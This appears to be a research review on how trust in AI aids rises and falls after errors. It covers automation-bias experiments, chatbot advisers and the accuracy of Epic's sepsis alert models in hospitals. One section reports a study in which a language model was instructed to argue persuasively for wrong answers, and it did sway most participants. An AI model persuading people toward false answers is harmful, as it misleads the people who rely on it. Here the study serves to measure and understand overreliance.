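Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, found no sign that an error at the beginning of a person's experience with an AI damages trust more than one at the end. We would expect such a difference if first impressions are so durable. They asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children from harmful images. Each person saw an AI classify 14 images and then rated their trust from 1 to 5. For most groups, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous, either at the start, at the end or at a random position. The other groups saw no error. A separate panel of 117 people had rated how severe such mistakes were.

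Trust was lowest after a severe error on the last image, averaging 2.72, compared with 3.35 after a mild error on that image. For severe and mild errors combined, trust averaged 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last. That gap is small, and the significant differences between individual groups all came from the military scenario. None was between severe first errors and severe last errors, which would have been the best evidence that people forgive an early failure.

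An ideal learner would draw the same conclusion from 13 right answers and one wrong one in any order. Real people may give recent events more weight, but Freel and colleagues measured trust only once, straight after the final image. Participants who saw the error first had 13 correct answers to recover from it, while those who saw it last had none. Trust in the second group might have recovered just as well after 13 more correct answers.

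The written comments show some people changing their minds. One participant in the social media scenario, where the stakes were lower, wrote that the AI "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". Another, who had also seen it get only the first image wrong, concluded that people should always check its work. Checking is reasonable if a mistake could kill someone and the tool has succeeded only 13 times. But a single trust rating can't show whether someone would check the tool or stop using it.

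### When a rating stays the same

Most of this evidence consists of ratings, and people often leave their ratings unchanged. Biswas and colleagues examined 7,200 trials by 240 people, who each did ten grammar tasks, ten travel-planning tasks and ten tasks that involved answering questions about images. On each trial, a participant saw an AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and then estimated on a scale from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future. The estimates did not change at all in 67.3 per cent of cases, and moved by less than five points in another 9 per cent.

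A person's belief can change even when their report of it does not. The ideal learner who needed forty successes in a row to raise her estimate from 70 to 90 per cent moved her belief by an average of half a point per success. If she reports it to the nearest five points, she will move the slider only four times in forty trials, and 90 per cent of her reports will show no change although she learned something every time. Other people may not bother to move a slider for a small change, or may tire of being asked.

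On average, reported beliefs moved about half as far as the Beta–Bernoulli rule prescribes (a slope of 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match). Among reports that moved at all, the slope was 0.95. This shows that a low average can result from a mixture of large adjustments and none. The higher slope is not evidence that people learn almost perfectly when they pay attention, because it excludes the trials on which people reacted too little. People were more likely to move the slider when the outcome was further from what they had expected.

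Rounding does not explain all of the unchanged estimates. Some participants never changed their estimate within a task in all 30 trials, although their feedback was as surprising as everyone else's. Their final estimates of the AI's accuracy were off by about 30 points on average, compared with 21 for the rest. Rounding to the nearest five or ten is too small a change to explain a 30-point error. Either these people did not learn, or they did not think what they had learned was worth reporting. Differences between people may also be partly predictable. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) describes a model that predicts with 70 per cent accuracy which pattern a person's trust will follow over time.

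For a given degree of surprise, participants were somewhat less likely to change their estimate after the AI had been right than after it had been wrong. Failures may influence people more than successes do, but people whose estimates are already near the top of the scale also have little room to raise them. Biswas and colleagues do not claim to separate these two explanations.

The flat lines in the color experiments may therefore understate what participants learned, especially in Holland and colleagues' version, where reliance changed but trust did not. The original result is harder to dismiss this way, because Rittenberg's participants did move the slider down.

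### When the damage lasts

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), by a different Biswas, Ahana Biswas, simulates one way a bad start can stop mattering. In the simulation, 400 users each face 100 tasks. For each task, they work alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked or verify it. Verifying shows them how good the answer was, while accepting it unchecked leaves a vaguer and more favorable impression. Users also learn from their neighbors' results, and seeing neighbors accept answers unchecked makes them more inclined to do the same. As Biswas strengthened this social influence, verification fell from 29 per cent of choices to 0.2 per cent. At every strength of influence, populations that started with low trust ended up the same as those that started with high trust.

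The starting point stops mattering largely because of how the model works. A user who has given up on the AI still hears how it is doing for others, so she can't remain stuck at the opinion she held when she stopped using it. The model also caps the weight of accumulated evidence, so early experience fades. In a simplified version with identical users, a strong enough social pull can trap a population in either of two states, depending on where it starts, but differences between users prevent this in the full simulation. Users may still all settle into a bad state, since under a strong pull almost nobody checks anything. Because the AI's quality never changes, the simulation does not show how fast people would notice an improvement.

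In the experiments with people, early failure did lasting damage when an aid was useless for dozens of trials and then improved in small, unannounced steps, on a task where good advice was hard to tell from bad. Even then, the damage was clearer in ratings of trust than in reliance. Trust recovered when a visible fault appeared and then cleared in a plant that otherwise worked, and it rose when the aid was fairly good from the start. Holland and Neyedli's experiment is the exception, because people who saw every right answer still did not come to view an improving aid more favorably. If that result holds up, showing people that a tool now works is not always enough to change their minds.

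These experiments are weak evidence about wariness that lasts for months or years. The color task covered 300 images, and Freel and colleagues' study took about 14 minutes. Participants in the color experiments also weren't told that the aid had improved, as users of a replaced product usually are, so they had no reason to judge it afresh.

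## Whether seeing failures makes people check more

Wariness protects people only if those who have seen a tool fail get better at catching its next mistake, rather than just using it less. Trust ratings and counts of how often people follow the tool's advice can't show which happens. A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology measured people's checking directly.

### Operators who met failures in training

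The group's participants were engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a leak, blocked valve or other fault occurred, an automated aid raised an alarm, gave a diagnosis and proposed a repair. Participants had to click to see the readings that could confirm or refute the diagnosis, so the computer's log showed how many of the necessary readings each person had looked at before accepting it.

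*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, summarizes an early experiment in which all the operators were warned that an aid might fail, but only some saw it make wrong diagnoses during training. In the later test, those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked the aid's new diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard the warning. They did not look at the system any more often while the aid reported no fault. Many operators in this line of research still followed wrong advice. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reviews three of the experiments and reports that between 20 and 75 per cent of operators accepted a wrong diagnosis from an aid that had been working well. Those who accepted it had generally checked less than those who caught the error.

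In 2008 Bahner and colleagues tested an aid that missed faults rather than misdiagnosing them. During training, about half of their 23 operators saw the aid miss two of ten faults, while the others were only warned that it could fail. In the test, the operators who had seen it miss faults checked about 19 readings a minute while it reported nothing wrong, compared with 14 in the other group. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18 per cent of the operators who had seen it do so in training failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 80 per cent of those who had only been warned.

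But the operators who had seen a failure learned to watch only for that kind of failure, and they did not check diagnoses more thoroughly than the other group. Both groups looked at about 60 per cent of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis. When the aid finally gave a wrong one, 74 per cent of all operators followed it, with no difference between the groups.

The warned group soon did almost as well as the other group. When the aid overlooked a second fault, 22 per cent of the warned group missed it, compared with 18 per cent of the other group. The warned group seem to have learned from a single failure in use what they had not learned from the warning. But each group had about ten people, so one person changes a group's figure by about ten points.

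Another process-control experiment tested 45 people a week after three and a half hours of training. Those who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very likely to accept its diagnosis when it instead misdiagnosed a fault. Differences in trust between the training groups disappeared during the test.

An experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, published in 2010, shows how long extra checking can last within a session. They told all 88 participants that the aid was imperfect and that they should always check its diagnoses. For half of them, the first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave either five or twenty correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

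In the longer sessions, which took about two hours, people who had seen the early failure looked at 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, against 92.0 per cent for the rest. Their trust fell sharply after the failure and slowly recovered, but they kept checking just as thoroughly. They did not take measurably longer to reach a decision. They went on using the aid while checking its output more carefully, which is close to what defenders of wariness hope for.

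At the end, 2 of the 44 people who had seen an early failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. If this last failure was typical, seeing an earlier one raised the share of failures that a check catches from about 80 to 95 per cent. For a tool that fails 10 per cent of the time, at the costs assumed in the earlier calculation, that would double the value of checked use from about 3 to 6 per use.

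But nearly all of that difference comes from the shorter sessions. After five correct diagnoses, none of the 22 people who had seen a failure accepted the wrong one, compared with 6 of the 22 who hadn't. After twenty, 2 people who had seen a failure accepted it, compared with 3 who hadn't. The extra checking lasted for two hours, but it is much less clear that it still protected people from accepting a wrong diagnosis by then.

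People can also open a reading without taking it in. Of the 11 people who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, but 4 of those 5 could not correctly report what they had just looked at. A log of clicks will therefore overstate how much people check, and if staff must open a patient's chart before dismissing an alert, they may open it but do little checking.

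In their 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that automation bias, the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search for information, "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The Berlin results fit that conclusion if "prevented" means eliminated. The results also suggest that seeing a failure has an effect beyond that of instructions, since everyone in these experiments got the instructions but the people who had seen a failure still behaved differently.

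### Closer checking or less use

Recent experiments with AI tools more often measure use. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people diagram-making tasks and a generative AI tool with errors planted in 10, 30 or 50 per cent of its output. People who saw more errors used the tool less. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

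It makes sense to use a tool less when it is wrong half the time. But use would have dropped the same way whether people had started inspecting each diagram or had lost patience, so the result is evidence that they relied on the tool less, not that they checked its output more carefully.

The experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) provides no clear evidence that people disengage after an AI makes an obvious mistake. Participants could revise their beliefs about images after seeing an AI's recommendation. The analysis counts a recommendation as an obvious mistake if it contradicted a belief the participant held very firmly and barely changed it. On the next image, participants revised their beliefs 10.7 per cent of the time, compared with 22.0 per cent otherwise. However, most of these events involved people who seldom change their minds. After adjustment for differences between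 participants, rounds and recommendations, the gap shrank from 11 percentage points to 0.7 and was no longer statistically significant.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which measures against overreliance, such as designs that force people to think before they accept an answer, made people follow the AI less but did not make them better at choosing when to follow it. A more useful test would count the errors people catch. One experiment listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) did this. The researchers described the AI's typical failures to some users and measured how many errors users detected and how much they relied on the AI.

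### When nobody points out the mistakes

The Berlin operators could learn that the aid had failed when the experimenters told them about faults they had missed in training or when a wrong repair left the alarm on. Chatbot users often get no such signal. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens without one in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. It built up a record over the first four conversations, arguing for the right answer in all, half or none of them in the first two experiments,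 and in all or none in the third. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's original answer. The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer, which counted as persuasion.

| Final question | Adviser's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
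| One the participant was unsure of (Experiments 1 and 2) | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| | Half right | 80% | 88% |
| | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| One the participant had confidently right (Experiment 3) | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference. The gap between 38 and 48 per cent is therefore not evidence that people preferred the adviser that was always wrong. Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times with different people, but Jones and colleagues assigned feedback at random in Experiment 3 and got the same pattern.

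On that last question the participant was right and the adviser was wrong, so 67 per cent of the people whose adviser had been right four times gave up a correct answer they had been about 95 per cent sure of. Feedback protected people with a bad adviser, but it left those with a good one vulnerable to its first mistake. Something similar happened to operators who had only seen the Berlin aid work.

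Even with feedback, people did not fully distrust an adviser that had been wrong. In Experiment 1, an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61 per cent of people on a question they were unsure about. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance. In Experiment 3, some participants got a one-line message stating an answer instead of a conversation. With feedback, messages from a source that had always been wrong persuaded only 6 per cent of them, while the adviser that could argue its case persuaded 21 per cent of the people who talked with it.

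Without feedback, people could doubt a particular answer without concluding that the adviser was a poor guide to the next one. In Experiment 2, they rated the adviser that was always wrong as mistaken more often than the one that was always right, by 4.0 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale. During the first four conversations, on questions they felt sure about, they also resisted its false claims more often than the other adviser's true ones. Yet 89 per cent of them followed the adviser that was always wrong on the final question.

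Jones and colleagues predicted that a bad record would make people think harder, and so make them better at telling true arguments from false ones. Experiment 1 could test this because the adviser's final answer was right for about half the participants. The prediction failed. People whose adviser had been right half the time were not significantly better at telling true arguments from false ones than people whose adviser had always been right, and people whose adviser had always been wrong did worse on one of the two measures. Across all three groups, 51 per cent of participants had the final question right before the conversation and 47 per cent after it. Feedback made people less willing to follow a bad adviser, but there was no sign that it made them better at judging what the adviser told them. However, participants had agreed not to look anything up, so they could check the adviser's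 claims only by thinking about them or questioning it.

In these experiments, people's trust started high and fell when they learned of mistakes. In Experiment 4, which used a newer model and gave everyone feedback, the model persuaded 83 per cent of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation, before it had a track record, compared with 50 per cent for human advisers. By the last conversation, the model persuaded 90 per cent of people if it had been right every time and 55 per cent if it had been right half the time.

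The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students, nobody earned money for correct answers, and five short conversations are not much experience. People with more at stake might argue back or notice more. On the other hand, an adviser that is wrong every time should be unusually easy to recognize as unreliable, while a product that is wrong once in twenty answers gives its users far fewer errors to notice.

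If these results carry over to ordinary use, lasting distrust should be most common where failures are obvious, and lasting trust where they are hidden. One tool can produce both. A nurse who answers a false alarm sees at once that the patient is not ill. When the software gives no alert for a patient who is getting worse, she may not find out for hours, and may never connect the decline to the missing alert. She would then learn to doubt the alerts but still assume that patients without one are fine. The Berlin experiments suggest that false alarms will not teach her to question that assumption, so a hospital that wants staff to watch for missed patients has to tell them which patients the software missed.

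## The Epic sepsis model and its second version

Many real hospitals closely resemble the imaginary one at the start, which replaced its poor sepsis alert. In 2018 Epic Systems released a program that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic sells electronic record software to 56 per cent of American hospitals and health systems, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, and hundreds of hospitals switched the program on. It performed poorly, and in November 2022 Epic released a better second version.

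Researchers have tested both versions on hundreds of thousands of patients, but they mostly measured the software's accuracy rather than how staff responded to it. Their results are a better guide to what a hospital loses when staff ignore the alerts than to how often staff ignore them.

Sepsis damages the patient's organs. Antibiotics and intravenous fluids can save the patient, but doctors often can't tell in the early hours whether someone has sepsis or a different illness. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, report that about 1.7 million American adults are in hospital with sepsis each year, and cite research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4 per cent increase in mortality. A program that recognized sepsis even an hour or two before doctors could therefore be valuable.

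### From a score to an alert

The first version scores each patient from 0 to 100 by adding up weighted facts from the patient's record, such as age, laboratory results and medication, and updates the score every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and the software raises an alert when a patient's score reaches it. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6, as Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. A lower threshold catches more patients with sepsis but also produces more false alarms.

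In 2021 researchers at Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, using the threshold of 6.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that an alert catches, here 843 of 2,552, or 33 per cent. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, here 843 of 6,971, or 12 per cent. The number needed to evaluate, which is 1 divided by the PPV, is how many alerts staff must look into to find one true case. Staff who assessed each flagged patient once would have seen about eight for each one with sepsis.

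Even that overstates how useful the alerts were, because doctors were already treating most of the 843. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients to find one whom clinicians had missed.

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team trying to catch as many cases as possible, and that nurses and attending physicians should use a higher one. It also said, in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that the model would probably have found 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The second point is fair, since the model is meant to find such patients. The first is weaker, because the researchers' threshold of six was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have reduced false alarms only by making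 the model miss more than the 67 per cent of cases it already missed.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures a model's performance without depending on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The Michigan researchers measured 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated them from when a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognized. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies of the model and reports a similar AUROC of 0.65.

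### Alerts that came after the doctors

Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at noon and orders antibiotics. The order goes into the patient's record, the model counts it as a sign of sepsis, and an alert appears at 12:15. The alert is correct, but the doctor learns nothing from it.

Kamran and colleagues measured how much of the first version's accuracy came from alerts like this, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. When they counted every score up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also excluded scores from after a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate (which builds up in the blood in severe illness). Any model would do somewhat worse with only the early part of a patient's record, but one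 that does no better than chance at that stage can't help a doctor who hasn't yet thought of sepsis.

Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found similar results at two emergency departments in Houston. They examined 145,885 visits from 2023, when the first version interrupted staff with a pop-up as they opened a patient's chart. Only 550 of 7,183 alerts, or 7.6 per cent, preceded sepsis by six hours or less. Of the patients with an alert, 31 per cent had sepsis at some point in their hospital stay, but half of the alerts for those patients appeared after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

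The best evidence in the model's favor is a randomized trial with 598 patients in one emergency department, where both doctors and a pharmacist received the warning. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and that the median time patients spent alive and out of hospital over the next 28 days rose from 22.5 to 24.1 days. Yasir Tarabichi, one of the researchers, said that the pharmacists appreciated the system most, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. A pharmacist who is expecting the order can prepare the drug sooner even if the doctor has already recognized the sepsis, so a model that finds few new cases may still save time. The trial can't separate the effect of the score from that of involving the pharmacist.

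### The alert surge of 2020

The model's users faced many more alerts when COVID-19 arrived. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it, counting at most one alert per patient per day. Alerts rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of patients fell by 35 per cent. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 per cent, so a nurse with the same number of patients would have seen more than twice as many alerts. Two weeks later, there were more than 1,500 alerts a day.

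Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That can explain why a larger share of them set off alerts, but having fewer healthy patients can't raise the total number of alerts. The extra alerts must have come largely from new patients or from patients who were getting worse.

In April 2020, less than a month after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. Frequent false or useless alerts can lead staff to ignore later ones, a problem called alert fatigue. Wong and colleagues did not check whether the extra alerts were accurate. Some may have been, since more than a quarter of patients in hospital with COVID-19 during the first wave died or needed intensive care. But hospitals had built their sepsis routines around bacterial infections, so even a correct warning could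 start the wrong routine.

This is one of the clearer cases in which wariness helped. The nurses reported the problem, so the hospital could stop the alerts for everyone. If each nurse had started closing them unread instead, the interruptions would have continued, and managers might have kept believing that someone was reading the alerts. Pausing the alerts was also easier to reverse than a habit of ignoring them would have been. Michigan later turned them back on, and the first version was still triggering them when the hospital installed the second in November 2024.

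### Whether version 2 is reliable

The second version combines the results of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' records.

The most informative test of the second version so far is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which covers 227,091 hospital visits, 7,401 of them with sepsis, in four health systems. The researchers collected the data just after each system switched versions. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one kept calculating scores in the background, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients.

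The new version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the health system, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. To compare alerts, the researchers set each version's threshold so that it would catch 60 per cent of cases. The PPV was then 13 to 26 per cent for the new version and 7 to 14 per cent for the old, which means the new version gave 3 to 7 false alerts for every true one and the old version gave 6 to 13. The table shows the new version's results.

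| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold needed | False alarms among other patients | PPV | Alerts per case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% | 21 |

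The model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it best in Cleveland, but its alerts were more often right in Oregon because sepsis was more than three times as common there. Of 1,000 patients in Oregon, 64 have sepsis, and the model catches 38 of them and wrongly flags about 112 others. Of 1,000 patients in Cleveland, 18 have sepsis, and the model catches 11 of them and wrongly flags about 39 others.

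The last column shows that staff would have to look into or silence between 21 and 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis arising within 12 hours. This measure is more practical because a nurse who gets an alert wants to know whether the patient is about to become septic, and a case that develops six days later matters little for that purpose.

The new version seems to have fixed the old one's worst weakness. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC barely changed, ranging from 0.80 to 0.90. The typical true alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order, depending on the health system.

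The alerts could have inflated these results, because a doctor who sees one may order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis that the researchers used. This could have helped only the new version, since nobody saw the old one's scores. But sepsis did not become more common at any of the four systems after the switch, and Dutta and colleagues got a similar result without showing anyone the scores. They retrained the second version on records from Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, and tested it on 198,494 visits. The AUROC was 0.89. It did not fall when they left out scores produced after the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures, but it dropped to 0.75 when they left out those produced after the first lactate test.

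Their figures also show how many more alerts it takes to catch more cases. Out of 1,000 visits, 29 involve sepsis. At a higher threshold, which catches 60 per cent of them, the model flags about 88 patients and finds 18 cases. At a lower one, which catches 82 per cent, it flags about 212 and finds 24. Each additional case therefore takes about 19 more alerts, compared with five per case at the higher threshold.

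The 60 per cent figure in the four-system study leaves out some patients. The new version needs a blood count to produce a dependable score in the first hour of a visit, so the researchers excluded anyone who became septic in that hour before the result was available. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If we include them, the model gave advance warning of about 42 per cent of cases there.

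### Counting patients and counting alerts

Most of these studies measure whether the model ever flagged a patient before sepsis began. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) shows how much that choice of measure matters. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues ran the second version silently on 31,951 hospital stays at three Boston-area hospitals, without retraining it on local records.

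When assessed per patient, the model did about as well as in the other studies, with an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. The researchers then took each hour of each stay separately, checked whether the score had reached the threshold in the previous two hours, and looked for sepsis in the next eight. The hourly analysis gave an AUROC of 0.62 and about 24 false alerts for every true one.

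Both counts come from the same scores. If a patient who never develops sepsis has a high score for ten hours, the first method records one false alert and the second about ten. The first method also leaves out alerts that appeared too early in patients who did become septic. Few hospitals would interrupt a nurse every hour about the same patient, so her experience probably falls between the two figures. The lack of local retraining may also have made the model look worse. In Massachusetts, Dutta and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.84 from their retrained version when they judged each score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

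Silencing further alerts for a while after the first may protect staff from fatigue, but it may also suppress alerts they need. Wong and colleagues recommend some form of silencing and found that an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts, though it did not make the remaining ones much more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues found that the same rule lowered the AUROC in their data to 0.53, almost as bad as chance. Scores reach the threshold most often in the first two hours after admission. If that early alert is false and the patient starts to become septic five hours later, the software sends no alert.

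### What staff lose by ignoring the alerts

The second version is clearly better at the task, but a nurse would have trouble noticing. At the four health systems, the only change to the routine was which version triggered the alerts. Suppose one alert in ten used to be right and one in five is now. Even if she followed up every alert and learned how each patient fared, she would need to see nearly 70 alerts on average before the evidence favored an improvement by 20 to 1. At three alerts a week, that would take more than five months.

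At Michigan she might see no improvement. In the 2021 study, the first version flagged 17 per cent of patients without sepsis and caught 33 per cent of those with it. In the 2026 study, the second version also flagged 17 per cent of patients without sepsis but caught 60 per cent of those with it. Despite this large improvement, the share of alerts that were correct (the PPV) rose only from 12 to 13 per cent, because sepsis was less common among the patients in the later study. The improvement consists of patients whom the old version would have missed, and the PPV doesn't measure how many patients are missed. The comparison is rough, since the two studies defined sepsis differently and the later one included people who came only to the emergency department.

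How much harm wariness of the first version did depends on what following its alerts would have achieved. If staff need ten minutes to assess a flagged patient, assessing all 6,971 in the 2021 study would have taken about 1,160 hours over ten and a half months. Following every alert would have prevented about two deaths, assuming that it brought treatment forward by three hours for each of the 183 patients whom clinicians had missed, that one in ten of them would otherwise have died, and that each hour of delay really does raise the risk of death by 4 per cent.

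A hospital might reasonably decide to spend 1,160 hours of nurses' time to prevent two deaths. But the estimate assumes that staff would have recognized sepsis in all 183 patients, and the nurses could have done some good elsewhere in that time. Ignoring any single alert was usually safe, because in 37 of 38 cases the patient either did not have sepsis or was already getting timely treatment. Staff who were wary of the first version probably lost little, except where a hospital had found a better use for the alerts, as in the trial with the pharmacist.

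Ignoring the second version does more harm than ignoring the first. For every 1,000 patients with sepsis, the first version produced about 2,700 alerts at Michigan, 72 of them for septic patients whom clinicians had missed. With a sensitivity of 60 per cent and a PPV of 20 per cent, the second would produce 3,000. If clinicians had missed the same share of the septic patients flagged by each version, 130 of those alerts would be for patients they had missed, nearly twice as many for about the same amount of work. The real share could be higher, since the second version more often warns clinicians before they act, but none of the validation studies measured it. The studies also did not count the unnecessary antibiotics and tests that patients avoided because somebody doubted a false alert.

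One paper, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026), has now estimated the effect on patients. It compares 14,254 hospital stays after one health system made Epic's model visible to clinicians with 86,884 stays before. Mortality afterwards was 1.21 per cent, whereas a statistical model built on the earlier stays predicted 1.82 per cent. Patients also received antibiotics less often than predicted. The model went live in August 2024, so it may well have been the second version, though the abstract doesn't name the version.

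The effect looks too large for the alert to have caused it. There were a third fewer deaths among all inpatients, but sepsis contributes to only about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, so the alert would have had to prevent nearly every death involving sepsis. The two groups of patients may also have differed. The study includes about 195 stays a day from before the change and 111 a day from after it, and the later period ran only from late August to December. Sepsis was also less common in the later period.

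Research on the first version has a similar weakness. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital fell by 44 per cent after the alerts began. They caution that staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if nobody's treatment improves. To learn how much ignoring the second version harms patients, researchers would have to assign the alerts at random.

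### Hospitals that kept version 1

In August 2025, nearly three years after the second version came out, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first, according to Epic. Another 95, with a total of 731 hospitals, were using the second. The Houston hospitals had started using the first version in December 2022, a month after Epic released the second and more than a year after the Michigan study.

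Changing versions takes work. Mass General Brigham had to match the model's inputs to its own records and retrain the model on about 250,000 visits before it could begin a silent test. But the delay also shows that an institution and its staff can make opposite mistakes about the same tool. A nurse who has learned to close the alerts unread may work for a hospital that has never checked whether they are useful. Her doubts will not improve the software unless someone who can replace it hears about them.

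Michigan's own researchers published the most damaging evidence against the first version in 2021, and the hospital went on using it for three more years. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to compare the two versions by running both silently side by side, but they could not because all four health systems had come to depend on the alerts for patient care.

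## Hospitals that adopted a new alert after an old one was rejected

Clinicians at Intermountain Healthcare in Utah, Johns Hopkins in Maryland and Yale New Haven Health in Connecticut rejected or ignored one warning system but later used another, so bad experience with the old system didn't stop them from using the new one. These cases are better evidence than the studies of Epic's second sepsis model, which don't show whether staff ignored it because the first model was poor. But each hospital also changed when the warning came or what staff had to do about it, so we can't tell whether a better model would have been enough.

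### Waiting for the blood count at Intermountain

*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (Brown, Jones and colleagues, 2016) describes two earlier failures in Intermountain's emergency care. The organization had overestimated how well a rule-based alert would work. A separate prompt asked triage nurses to consider infection in patients with signs such as fever or a fast pulse, but at first it produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged.

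Clinicians themselves set the targets for the next alert, which used a statistical model. It was to catch 80 per cent of septic patients and give fewer than 15 false alarms a day. Clinicians also reviewed individual cases before the hospital chose a threshold score. When a patient reached that score, the computer sent a page and an email to the charge nurse, who oversees the shift.

At first, the alert came 60 minutes after the patient arrived. By then only about one patient in five had a white blood cell count, which often rises with infection, and clinicians tended to reject alerts based on vital signs alone. Intermountain therefore moved the alert to 90 minutes, when more laboratory results were available. Accuracy hardly changed, but Brown and colleagues, who built the alert, write that trust in it "improved substantially". This is their impression, and they did not measure trust or report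 how many alerts clinicians acted on.

A later alert can still do more good if staff act on it more often. Suppose that acting on an alert at 60 minutes brings treatment forward by two hours, and acting on one at 90 minutes brings it forward by an hour and a half. The later alert then saves at least as much time overall if staff act on at least a third more alerts, for example 60 per cent of them instead of 45.

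Brown and colleagues tested the alert on 93,773 emergency visits over 15 months, 352 of which involved severe sepsis or septic shock. It caught 76.4 per cent of these cases, with a false-positive rate of 4.7 per cent. The table compares the alert with a lower threshold the hospital could have chosen, and with the triage nurses' prompt, which was still running.

| Alert | Sensitivity | False alarms a day | PPV |
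|---|---|---|---|
| Model, threshold used | 76.4% | 9.6 | 5.8% |
| Model, lower threshold | 85.2% | 15.0 | 4.2% |
| Triage nurses' prompt | 54.3% | 6.4 | 6.1% |

Only one alert in 17 at Intermountain was right. Epic's first version did better on this measure at Michigan, yet nurses there complained of too many alerts. Intermountain's figure is lower partly because it counted only severe cases that went straight to intensive care, so many of its "false" alarms may have been for seriously ill patients. But ten false alarms a day is also manageable for a department that sees about 200 patients, and its clinicians had agreed to tolerate more.

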